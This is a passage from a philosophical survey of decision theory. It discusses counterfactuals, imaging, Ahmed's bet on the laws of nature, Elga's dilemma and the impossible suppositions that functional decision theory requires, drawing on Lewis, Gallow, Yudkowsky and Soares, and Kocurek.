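Conditioning discards w₃ and scales up the other two probabilities in proportion so that they add to 1. Imaging moves the whole 0.5 from w₃ to w₁ and leaves w₂ unchanged. Suppose C is true at w₁ and false at w₂. The counterfactual A □→ C is then true at w₁, where A and C both hold, and at w₃, whose closest A-world is w₁. Its probability is therefore 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, which is the probability of C after imaging. The conditional probability of C given A is only 0.4.

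Fusco's example in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* shows why an agent might care about the difference between conditioning and imaging. Learning that you own a Rolex gives you evidence that you are rich, but buying one makes you poorer. Conditioning is therefore suited to learning that you own the watch, and imaging to deciding whether to buy it.

### When no particular outcome would result

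The Gibbard-Harper formula works only if, for each act, there is always some outcome that would result from it. Gallow shows how it can otherwise fail in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. A coin is about to be flipped, and you are offered a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if the coin lands heads. If you took the bet, you would lose either $99 or $100. Suppose heads-worlds and tails-worlds tie for closest. Then, on Lewis's truth rule, "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" and "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" both have probability zero, so the bet has an expected utility of zero. Refusing also has an expected utility of zero, so the formula wrongly permits you to pay $100 for a chance of $1.

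Accepting conditional excluded middle is not enough to solve this problem, because Stalnaker's supervaluation method leaves both counterfactuals indeterminate. If one of them is true but unknown, as on Hawthorne's view, you can give each a probability of one half, and the bet has an expected utility of −$99.50.

Lewis offered a more general repair in 1981. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a full specification of how the things the agent cares about depend, and do not depend, on her present acts. She works out how good the act would be under each hypothesis and weighs the results by how probable the hypotheses are:

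U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(AK)

Newcomb's problem has two relevant hypotheses, one for a full box and one for an empty box, and the calculation is the same as before. In the coin case, the only hypothesis is that if you took the bet, you would have a one-half chance of losing $99 and a one-half chance of losing $100. The value of betting is therefore −$99.50, so you should refuse.

Lewis thus denied that there is always a fact about what would happen, but assumed that there is always a fact about what the chances would be. He admitted to "misgivings" about this assumption, because it means accepting conditional excluded middle for statements about chance. In 1999, James Joyce gave an example where even the chances seem unsettled. If you had one more child than you will ever actually have, what would be the chance of her becoming a dentist? Joyce thought the facts do not support any answer.

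Joyce, and Jordan Howard Sobel before him, therefore used a form of imaging that can divide a world's probability among several A-worlds. In the coin case, a world where you refuse the bet gives half its probability to a world where you bet and the coin lands heads, and half to one where you bet and it lands tails. If Pᴬ(W) is the probability of world W after imaging on A, then

U(A) = Σ Pᴬ(W) · V(W)

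This also gives −$99.50. Gallow proves that the formula agrees with Lewis's when the counterfactual chances are settled, imaging follows them, and the agent has no special evidence about the future. When the chances are partly settled, Joyce requires only that the imaged probabilities stay within the limits those chances set.

### Hedden and Gallow on the name

None of these formulas contains a causal term, and Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that counterfactual decision theory differs from causal decision theory and is better. In one of his cases, someone wants a window broken and sees another person's rock already flying towards it. If he throws a rock too, it will knock the other one aside and break the window, so his throw would cause the result he wants. But the window would break anyway, and throwing takes effort. Someone who considers only whether an act has good effects may favour throwing,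 but the counterfactual formula assigns a higher expected utility to doing nothing.

Gallow replies that the founders of causal decision theory nearly all stated it with counterfactuals. Brian Skyrms preferred to speak of factors outside the agent's influence, but also accepted a counterfactual version. Gallow takes "causal" to refer to what the agent can influence. The throw would cause the window to break, but *whether* he throws has no influence on *whether* it breaks, so a causal decision theorist should also tell him not to bother. Gallow concedes that Lewis and Skyrms sometimes wrote as if good effects were what mattered, but treats these passages as slips.

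The dispute seems to be mostly about terminology. Hedden accepts the Gibbard-Harper formula and wrote of Joyce's theory that "my only objection is terminological". One substantive difference is that Hedden doubts Lewis's repair, because he thinks that if there is no fact about what would happen, there is sometimes no fact about the chances either.

### A bet on the laws

Arif Ahmed found a much more serious problem in 2013. Let D be the claim that certain deterministic laws hold without exception. A physicist is 99% confident of D and must bet either on it or against it. If she bets on D, she wins $1 if it is true and loses $1 if it is false. If she bets against D, the payoffs are reversed. She knows she cannot influence the laws, so it seems obvious that she should bet on D.

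On Lewis's ranking, however, if D is true, a small miracle would have made it false had she acted differently. Suppose that, given D, she thinks she is equally likely to take either bet. Suppose also that, if D is in fact false, it would be false whichever bet she took. The payoffs are then:

| Actual situation | Probability | If she bet on D | If she bet against D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is true and she bets on it | 0.495 | +$1 | +$1 |
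| D is true and she bets against it | 0.495 | −$1 | −$1 |
| D is false | 0.01 | −$1 | +$1 |

When D is true and she bets on it, she wins. Had she bet against it, D would have been false, so she would have won that bet too. When D is true and she bets against it, she loses, and she would also have lost by betting on it. Each of these two rows contributes equally to the scores of both bets, so only the row where D is false makes a difference. Betting on D scores −$0.01 and betting against it scores +$0.01.

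Betting against D comes out ahead however confident she is in D, short of certainty, because the gap between the bets is always twice the probability that D is false. Changing the even chance of taking each bet would raise or lower both scores by the same amount. The result does depend on her giving some probability to D's being false whatever she does. McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that if she gives this no probability, the formula permits her to bet against D but doesn't require it. That is hardly better for someone who is almost certain that D is true.

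### Elga's dilemma

Elga (2021) proved in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that an obvious response, finding a better ranking of worlds, is not enough. He considers every theory that values an act by its expected value after the agent supposes, in some way, that she performs it. These theories include EDT, in which she supposes by conditioning, and those of Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Joyce. In each case, supposing must yield an ordinary probability function that makes the act certain.

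Elga then pairs the bet on the laws with a version of Newcomb's problem. In the bet on the laws, the physicist bets on D by raising her hand and against D by keeping it down. In the Newcomb version, H is the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, determines that she raises her hand. She receives $1,000,000 if H is true, and $1,000 if she keeps her hand down. She cannot influence the state of the world in 1900, so by the usual argument for two-boxing, she should keep her hand down.

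No theory of this type can have her bet on D in the one case and keep her hand down in the other. Write P↑ for her probabilities when she supposes that she raises her hand, and P↓ for her probabilities when she supposes that she keeps it down. The proof comes down to three steps:

1. If she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true. So P↑(D) is at most P↑(H).
2. Keeping her hand down should be better however small the $1,000 prize becomes. This requires P↑(H) to be at most P↓(H).
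3. If she keeps her hand down and H is true, D must be false. So P↓(H) is at most P↓(not-D).

It follows that P↑(D), her probability of winning if she bets on D, is at most P↓(not-D), her probability of winning if she bets against D. Betting on D therefore cannot be the better choice.

A defender of EDT can give up two-boxing. Someone who follows Dorr and lets the remote past vary can do the same in this special case, and bet on D because the laws stay fixed. But she then has trouble with bets about the past. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, imagine a scientist who is certain of determinism and almost certain that the universe was once in a particular state. (This is Timothy Luke Williamson, not the Timothy Williamson who defends the orthodox view of counterpossibles.) On Dorr's account, the scientist may bet against that hypothesis, for the same reason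 that Lewis's account lets the physicist bet against D. Dorr thinks such strange cases carry little weight, but Newcomb's problem is also strange.

### Sandgren and Williamson's reply

Williamson and Sandgren want a theory on which the laws and the past would have been the same if someone had acted otherwise. They offer two ways to get this. One is to add impossible worlds, which are ways things could not be, and let some of them count as closest. In such a world, D is true and the past is the same as ours, yet the physicist does what D and the past together rule out. She would then win by betting on D exactly when D is true, so betting on D has an expected value of 0.99 − 0.01 = +$0.98, and betting against it has an expected value of −$0.98. They add that the more impossibilities a world contains, the less close it is. Otherwise, the closest world in which she bets against D might be one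 in which she also bets on it, and wins.

The other way avoids impossible worlds by treating the bet as one about *this* world. If she had acted differently, the laws would have failed in the world that resulted, but it would still be true that our world obeys D. This also gives +$0.98 and −$0.98. They acknowledge an odd consequence. A physicist in a lawbreaking world who bets that "the actual laws" are not D, where "actual" refers to our world, loses even though D is false in that world. If a bookmaker insists that the bet is about whichever world results, they say that without impossible worlds this is not a genuine decision, because what depends on her act would itself depend on her act. That leaves her without advice about a bet that seems easy to describe, so using impossible worlds gives the more complete answer.

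Keeping the past and the laws fixed leads to trouble in another case of Ahmed's, from *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Let P be the claim that the state of the world millions of years ago, together with the actual laws, determines that Suzie takes Bet 2:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Bet 1 is better by $9 in each column, and she cannot influence P, so a causal decision theorist seems bound to recommend it. But she knows before she chooses that if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, and that if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1.

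Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, deal with this case by adding a step to Lewis's formula. For each act, the agent sets aside any dependency hypothesis under which she knows that the act would break the laws. She rescales the probabilities of the remaining hypotheses and calculates expected utility as usual. Suzie sets aside the hypotheses where P is true when she evaluates Bet 1, and those where P is false when she evaluates Bet 2. Bet 1 then has an expected utility of −$1 and Bet 2 has +$1, so she takes Bet 2. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know that any particular outcome would break a law, so she sets nothing aside and takes both boxes.

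Joyce would say that Suzie has no real decision to make, because the facts that fix her payoff also fix what she does. Sandgren and Williamson answer that she doesn't know which bet the past has fixed, so she can still deliberate and needs advice. They leave open how their own rule applies when she is only 99% sure that an outcome would break the laws. If she may set the outcome aside only when she is certain, a tiny loss of confidence can reverse the recommendation, but if 99% is enough, it is hard to explain why 98.99% should not be.

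### Gallow's reply

Gallow gets the bet on the laws right without impossible worlds by changing the truth rule for counterfactuals. He represents a situation with variables and equations that show which variables influence which. In this case the variables include which bet the physicist takes, whether any law fails and how much she wins. To evaluate "if she had bet against D", he changes the variable for her bet, holds fixed everything her bet does not influence, and works out her winnings from the equations. If no law actually fails, none fails after the change, so she would have lost.

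This depends on showing that her bet does not influence whether a law fails. On Gallow's account, it would do so only if some rule let us correctly infer from her choice whether a law fails, in every world not too different from ours. Suppose she bets on D and no law fails. In some nearby worlds she makes the same bet in a slightly different way, and on Lewis's ranking those worlds contain a miracle. A law can therefore fail or not fail given the same bet, so there is no such rule. A parallel argument shows that her choice doesn't influence the initial conditions of the universe.

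So if she had chosen differently, the laws would have held, and if she had chosen differently, the initial conditions would have been the same. Normally we could conclude that both would have been true together, which is impossible if the laws are deterministic. Gallow blocks this inference by allowing only variables that can vary independently into a single model. Her choice, the laws and the initial conditions cannot vary independently, so his theory leaves open whether the laws and initial conditions would both have stayed the same. This also lets the theory avoid Elga's proof, which requires the results of supposing an act to fit together in one probability function.

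The gap matters if she has to bet on the laws and the initial conditions together. Gallow thinks it is unclear what she should do, because two things can each be outside her control when their combination is not. For example, if she hasn't flipped a coin, she cannot control whether it lands heads or whether it lands tails, but she can control whether it lands neither way. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* objects that, on Gallow's theory, she should accept a favourable bet on the laws and another on the initial conditions, but the theory gives no answer if a bookmaker combines them into one bet. The coin example does not remove this objection, since the combined bet would pay her the same as the two separate bets.

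### Other replies

McNamara keeps the Gibbard-Harper formula but lets the question at issue limit which worlds count as closest, so when the question is whether D is true, acting otherwise would not change the answer. Elga had considered such an approach and thought it would be hard to extend to choices that combine a bet on the laws with a prize for the past. In Elga's description of Boris Kment's proposal, the agent assesses each act by assuming it is compatible with every truth she cannot influence. Fusco disputes Elga's assumption that the physicist has the same probabilities in both problems, because learning the prizes can change how likely she thinks she is to raise her hand, and with it her other probabilities, before she acts.

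## Supposing that a decision function had a different output

Agents rarely bet on the laws of nature, but functional decision theory (FDT) requires them to make impossible suppositions in nearly every choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) starts from the idea that an agent's decision is the output of a mathematical function, a fixed rule that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. Under FDT, she asks what would happen if the function she computes returned each act, rather than what would happen if she performed each act, as she would under CDT.

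The two questions can have different answers when something else computes the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the woman in Newcomb's problem and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither influences the other. The predictor works out what the woman's function returns, so if it returned something else, his forecast would be different too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. A coincidental match does not qualify. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the buyer in Paris had chosen green.

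This restriction separates FDT from EDT. Suppose a homeowner may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor knows whether she has them and sends her a letter only if she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or she has termites and will not pay. The letter arrives. EDT recommends paying, since paying would now prove that the house has no termites. FDT recommends refusing, because her decision function's output affects whether he sends the letter but not whether she has termites.

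### An impossible option under the old rule

A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the woman's function returns "take one box", it does so in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 is always 7336. Considering any other option therefore means supposing something impossible, and under Stalnaker's and Lewis's rules, anything would follow from that supposition.

As an illustration, which does not come from Yudkowsky and Soares, suppose she applies the Gibbard-Harper formula while certain that her function returns "take one box". All four outcomes of Newcomb's problem "would" then result if it returned "take both", so each has probability 1:

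U(two boxes) = 1,001,000 + 1,000,000 + 1,000 + 0 = $2,002,000

That is about twice the largest prize on offer. Taking one box, which is what her function actually returns, scores only $990,000. She should therefore take both boxes, because she is certain that she will take only one.

She may also be unsure what her function returns, as people are often unsure of the answer to a sum. Let q be her probability that it returns "take one box". Each option then scores $2,002,000 multiplied by the probability that it is the impossible one, plus its ordinary value multiplied by the probability that it is not:

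| q | Score for one box | Score for two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $990,000 | $2,002,000 |
| 0.9 | $1,091,200 | $1,802,900 |
| 0.5 | $1,496,000 | $1,006,500 |
| 0.1 | $1,900,800 | $210,100 |
| 0 | $2,002,000 | $11,000 |

The surer an agent is that she will not choose an option, the better that option looks. Lewis's alternative conditional has the opposite fault, because it makes all counterfactuals with impossible antecedents false and so gives an impossible option a score of zero. An agent certain that she will take both boxes then compares $11,000 for taking both with nothing for taking one, and takes both.

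In his blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal, made the general point that if supposing a mathematical falsehood means also supposing everything that follows from it, then "FDT is doomed".

### Working from a graph

Yudkowsky and Soares do not use the closest-world rule. They think of the scenarios an agent imagines as notes on scratch paper, which help her compare options and need not describe possible worlds. To construct these scenarios they borrow a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph represents a situation by variables and arrows, with an arrow from one variable to another that depends on it. Pearl's do-operator, written do(X = x), works as follows:

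1. Set X to x and delete any arrows that lead into X.
2. Follow the arrows out of X and recalculate every variable they reach.
3. Leave all the other variables alone.

A CDT agent applies the operator to her act. No arrow leads from the act to the prediction, so the probability that the opaque box is full stays the same and taking both boxes is better by $1,000. An FDT agent applies the operator to a variable for her function's output, which has one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. Setting the output to "take one box" therefore makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, and setting it to "take both" makes it 1% likely. Her expected payoffs are the same as EDT's, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so she takes one box. These payoffs do not depend on how sure she is of her choice. Even if she is certain that she will take one box, and so nearly certain that the opaque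 box is full, she lowers the probability that it is full to 1% when she considers taking both.

The supposition is still impossible, but this causes no trouble here, because the operator changes only the nodes downstream of the function and does not derive everything that follows from the supposition. The answer therefore depends on which arrows the graph contains. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they do not know how to find these arrows, and they call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. Pearl had explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody had done the same for logical dependence. If we remove the arrow from the function to the prediction, FDT recommends taking both boxes, so a graph with that arrow already assumes what a two-boxer would dispute, that she should let the prediction vary with her choice.

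In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) likewise concede that there is "no full theory of counterlogicals", meaning counterfactuals that suppose a logical falsehood. They assume only that all copies of a function would change together. They add that FDT needs an account of when two functions are similar, since a predictor may use only a rough approximation of the agent's function.

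### Supposing a different function

Yudkowsky and Soares reject a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a *different* function, which is possible and so seems to avoid these problems. The predictor forecasts the output of her actual function, d. If she imagines only that she uses some other function, f, his forecast about d stays the same and she has no reason to leave the second box behind. To make the forecast change, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved like f, and then she is again supposing that d returns something it does not.

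That argument is too quick. A predictor who studies the woman is trying to forecast what *she* will do, whichever function she uses. If she had used f all along, he would have found that out. Schwarz therefore suggests that she suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", and Kocurek develops a similar idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024). He reads "my decision function" as "whatever function I run", much as "the president" can mean whoever holds the office. People could have run different functions, so the supposition is possible. Kocurek favours CDT himself, but he thinks this reading is arguably enough to give FDT's defenders the verdict they want in Newcomb's problem.

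It gives that verdict only if the woman supposes that her function was different before the predictor examined her. On Lewis's ranking, the closest world in which she runs another function might be one where a small miracle changes her function just before she chooses. The forecast would then be the same as in our world, so she should take both boxes. Kocurek treats her function as a common cause of the forecast and the choice, so he needs it to change before the predictor examines her.

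Another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples is harder to explain without an impossible supposition. A woman and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. FDT recommends cooperating because the twins compute the same function. But suppose they came to reason alike independently. If the woman had run a different function, her twin would still have run the original one, so on Kocurek's reading she should defect and gain an extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares want logical dependence to hold even between calculators that humans and aliens invented separately, and for cases like these they need to suppose that the function itself had a different output, which is impossible.

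Supposing something possible can also be an advantage. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who believes that his father used FDT when facing the same choice. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have children. If he supposes only that *he* ran a different function, his father's choice stays the same and he can remain childless.

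Kocurek thinks the original problem can arise again for artificial agents. His two readings of "my decision function" coincide for an agent that is certain it would be running this same function whatever the function returned. Few people know their own decision-making well enough to be certain of that, though he says years of therapy or invasive brain scans might help. A program that can read its own source code may be certain of it, and the people who developed FDT had such programs in mind.

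But access to the code is not enough. A person who knows she is in Paris can suppose she is in Rome, and a program that knows its code can suppose that its programmers wrote something else. The program must also keep its code fixed while it supposes a different output. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares assume this without explaining why. The case of the independent twins suggests a reason, but it will persuade only those who already think the twins should cooperate.

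### Adding impossible worlds

For an agent who does hold her function fixed, the most direct repair is to extend the similarity ordering to impossible worlds. Daniel Nolan proposed in 1997 that some impossible worlds are closer to ours than others. A counterpossible is then true if its consequent holds in the closest worlds, possible or impossible, where its antecedent holds. For example, it is true that if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would not have ended world hunger, because a world where he only squares the circle is closer than one where he also ends hunger. The woman can likewise look for the closest impossible world in which her function returns "take both".

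At least two worlds are candidates for the closest one in which the function returns "take both". In the first, it returns "take both" wherever anything computes it, so the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty. In the second, it returns "take both" when the agent computes it but "take one" when the predictor does, so the box is still full. The first world has more orderly mathematics, while the second has the same past as ours until the agent chooses. FDT requires the first to be closer. Lewis's method of fitting the ranking to counterfactuals that people already accept is little help here, since one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether the box would have been empty.

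Nolan also suggested that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. Kocurek points out that an agent who holds her function fixed violates this condition. Suppositions such as "whatever function I run returns 'take both'" are true in some possible worlds where she runs a different function and takes both. But she has to treat an impossible world, in which her own function behaves differently, as closer than any of these.

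Timothy Williamson's defence of the old rule may be right about English, but it does not help an FDT agent. She would still score her impossible option at $2,002,000 and would need something other than counterfactuals to guide her.

Schwarz also objects that this kind of supposition makes the woman's probabilities incoherent. After supposing that her function returns "take both", she must still be certain of elementary arithmetic, or she could not count her winnings. But elementary arithmetic implies that her function returns "take one". She therefore gives probability 1 to some premises and 0 to a conclusion that follows from them, which the probability axioms forbid. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem of Joyce's about expected utility that assumes coherent probabilities. William MacAskill cited the objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019),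 where he used the symbol † for the kind of supposing that FDT requires and said he was not claiming that its meaning was clear.

Kocurek answers the charge that no probability function could represent an agent who supposes a contradiction. The answer separates the agent's logical words from the theorist's. An agent who supposes that A and not-A are both true gives probability 1 to the sentence "A and not-A" in her own language. A theorist describing her can use a second "not", which always has its classical meaning, to say that she gives probability 0 to A's being both true and, in that classical sense, not true. The probability axioms hold for the theorist's "not". This answer does not determine which arithmetical facts the agent should keep and which she should give up.

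The same idea leads to Kocurek's other proposal, that a counterpossible supposes a change in what words mean. Someone can apply a looser definition of "planet" to the same solar system and work out that if Pluto were a planet, there would be nine planets. On this view, the woman looks for other interpretations of her words that make "my function returns 'take both'" true, and asks what else they make true. This would explain how people can know counterpossibles, since they often reason with definitions they don't accept.

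But loosening the definition of "planet" doesn't add any objects to the solar system, and the woman wants to know whether the box would contain money in the ordinary sense of "money". Kocurek can allow for this because he pairs each interpretation with a world, and the box may really be empty in that world. The woman then has to choose among the pairs. Kocurek acknowledges that there are a vast number of interpretations, and that which ones are reasonable depends on context.

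### Finding the arrows

The forum post *Operationalizing FDT* tries to say where the graph of logical dependence comes from. It treats the arrows as a record of which facts are probabilistically independent of which others, once the agent takes further facts into account. An agent unsure about some mathematical claims can give probabilities to combinations of them and look for a graph that fits. This does not work for facts she already knows, since a claim with probability 1 is correlated with nothing. The post offers three ways to proceed:

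- The agent returns to an earlier state of her beliefs, or otherwise forgets the facts in question.
- She uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time, and consults its estimates from before it knew the answer.
- She counts two facts as connected if their shortest proofs share structure, so that a proof of one would help her to write a proof of the other. This needs no forgetting.

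The post's version of the do-operator also involves forgetting. Suppose a driver rescues a woman from the desert only because he foresees that she will pay him in town. The rescue is worth 1,000 to her and paying costs 1. In town, if she remembers where she is, not paying gives her 1,000 and paying gives her 999. If she first forgets everything that depends on her decision function's output, including that she is in town, not paying leaves her in the desert with nothing, so she pays.

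The agent starts with an intuitive guess at the graph and revises it until it fits the probabilities. The post concedes that a proper theory would remove this step, and that different graphs can fit the same probabilities but disagree about what would happen if the agent changed something. In Newcomb's problem, that disagreement can decide the choice. The woman's output and the forecast are just as strongly correlated whichever way the arrow between them points. If it points from the forecast to the output, the do-operator deletes it, so the forecast stays the same and she takes both boxes. Shared proof structure does not settle the direction either, because it is symmetric. The post argues that real graphs have so many variables that some further fact will probably reveal which way an arrow points. This is plausible for physical causes, where it has often worked, but the post gives no worked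 example for a decision function.

*A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, October 2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that the counterfactuals FDT needs do not exist and that the theory is therefore ill-defined. Yudkowsky and Soares had called the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. But a mathematician can do that while she doesn't know whether the conjecture is true. jessicata considers suppositions about a particular program's output, stated within a theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Such a theory can prove the output of any halting program by following its steps. An agent who supposes a different output therefore contradicts something she could check by running the program, and once she has checked it, she no longer has the mathematician's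 uncertainty.

This is a strong objection to the analogy with mathematicians. It is weaker against the proposal in *Operationalizing FDT*, which has the agent go back to a time before she knew the output. But she could go back to many earlier states of belief, and nobody has shown that they all yield the same arrows.

### Does CDT suppose impossibilities too?

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to critics that CDT faces much the same problem. In a deterministic world, only one of the acts a CDT agent compares is possible, so she too imagines what cannot happen. They conclude that any principled objection to an FDT agent's "control" over her function also counts against a CDT agent's control over her act.

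The two suppositions are very different for closest-world semantics. An act that the agent does not perform conflicts with the past and the laws taken together. Lewis allows a small miracle that breaks the actual laws, and Dorr allows a slightly different past. Either way, there is a complete and consistent world in which she performs the act, and the truth rule applies as usual. But a miracle cannot change arithmetic, so it cannot change what a decision function returns for a given input. A miracle could make a calculator show 3159 for 6288 + 1048, but the sum would still be 7336. Similarly, a miracle could make the woman take both boxes when her function returns "take one", but the function's output would be the same, and a predictor who had computed it correctly would still have filled the box.

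A causal decision theorist who follows Williamson and Sandgren in using impossible worlds for bets on the laws cannot object to FDT merely because it uses them too.

*Operationalizing FDT* gives another case that seems to favour the reply. Someone runs three simulations of a deterministic agent in identical circumstances, and each copy can press a button. If at least two press, the agent gets $1,000, and if exactly one presses, she loses $1. A CDT agent who expects the other copies not to press will not press either, to avoid the $1 penalty. The post calls this a "logically impossible penalty", since identical programs with identical inputs cannot behave differently, though it notes that FDT considers impossibilities too. But one copy could press alone if its hardware failed, so the penalty is impossible only if we assume that all three copies compute the function correctly. CDT may well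 give bad advice here, but it does so by considering a remote possibility that the agent can describe without contradiction.

Only the reply's point about control holds up. If a critic says that an FDT agent cannot control her function because its output is already fixed, a defender can answer that in a deterministic world her act was already fixed too. But this answer does not give the FDT agent a way to work out what a different output would lead to, whereas a CDT agent can at least use Lewis's ranking.

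FDT's defenders could say that neither agent needs worlds, only a useful model. *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) makes a case of this kind with a story about a robot that launches pizzas between asteroids. A complete simulation of the station includes the robot's program, so it can only show the hour-long route that the robot chose. A simpler simulation leaves the robot out and takes the launch velocity as an input. It shows that another route would have taken 15 minutes, and the judge in the story accepts this as evidence.

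The robot is easy to leave out because nothing else in the simulation computes what it will do, whereas in Newcomb's problem the predictor computes what the woman will do. If she leaves her own function out of the model and treats its output as an input, she still has to decide whether the predictor's calculation should take the same input, and the story includes no rule for this. The customer could also test the 15-minute route by launching another pizza at the same velocity, but the woman cannot test a different output by running her function again, because the same input gives the same output. She can observe what happens to people who choose differently, but they are running other functions.
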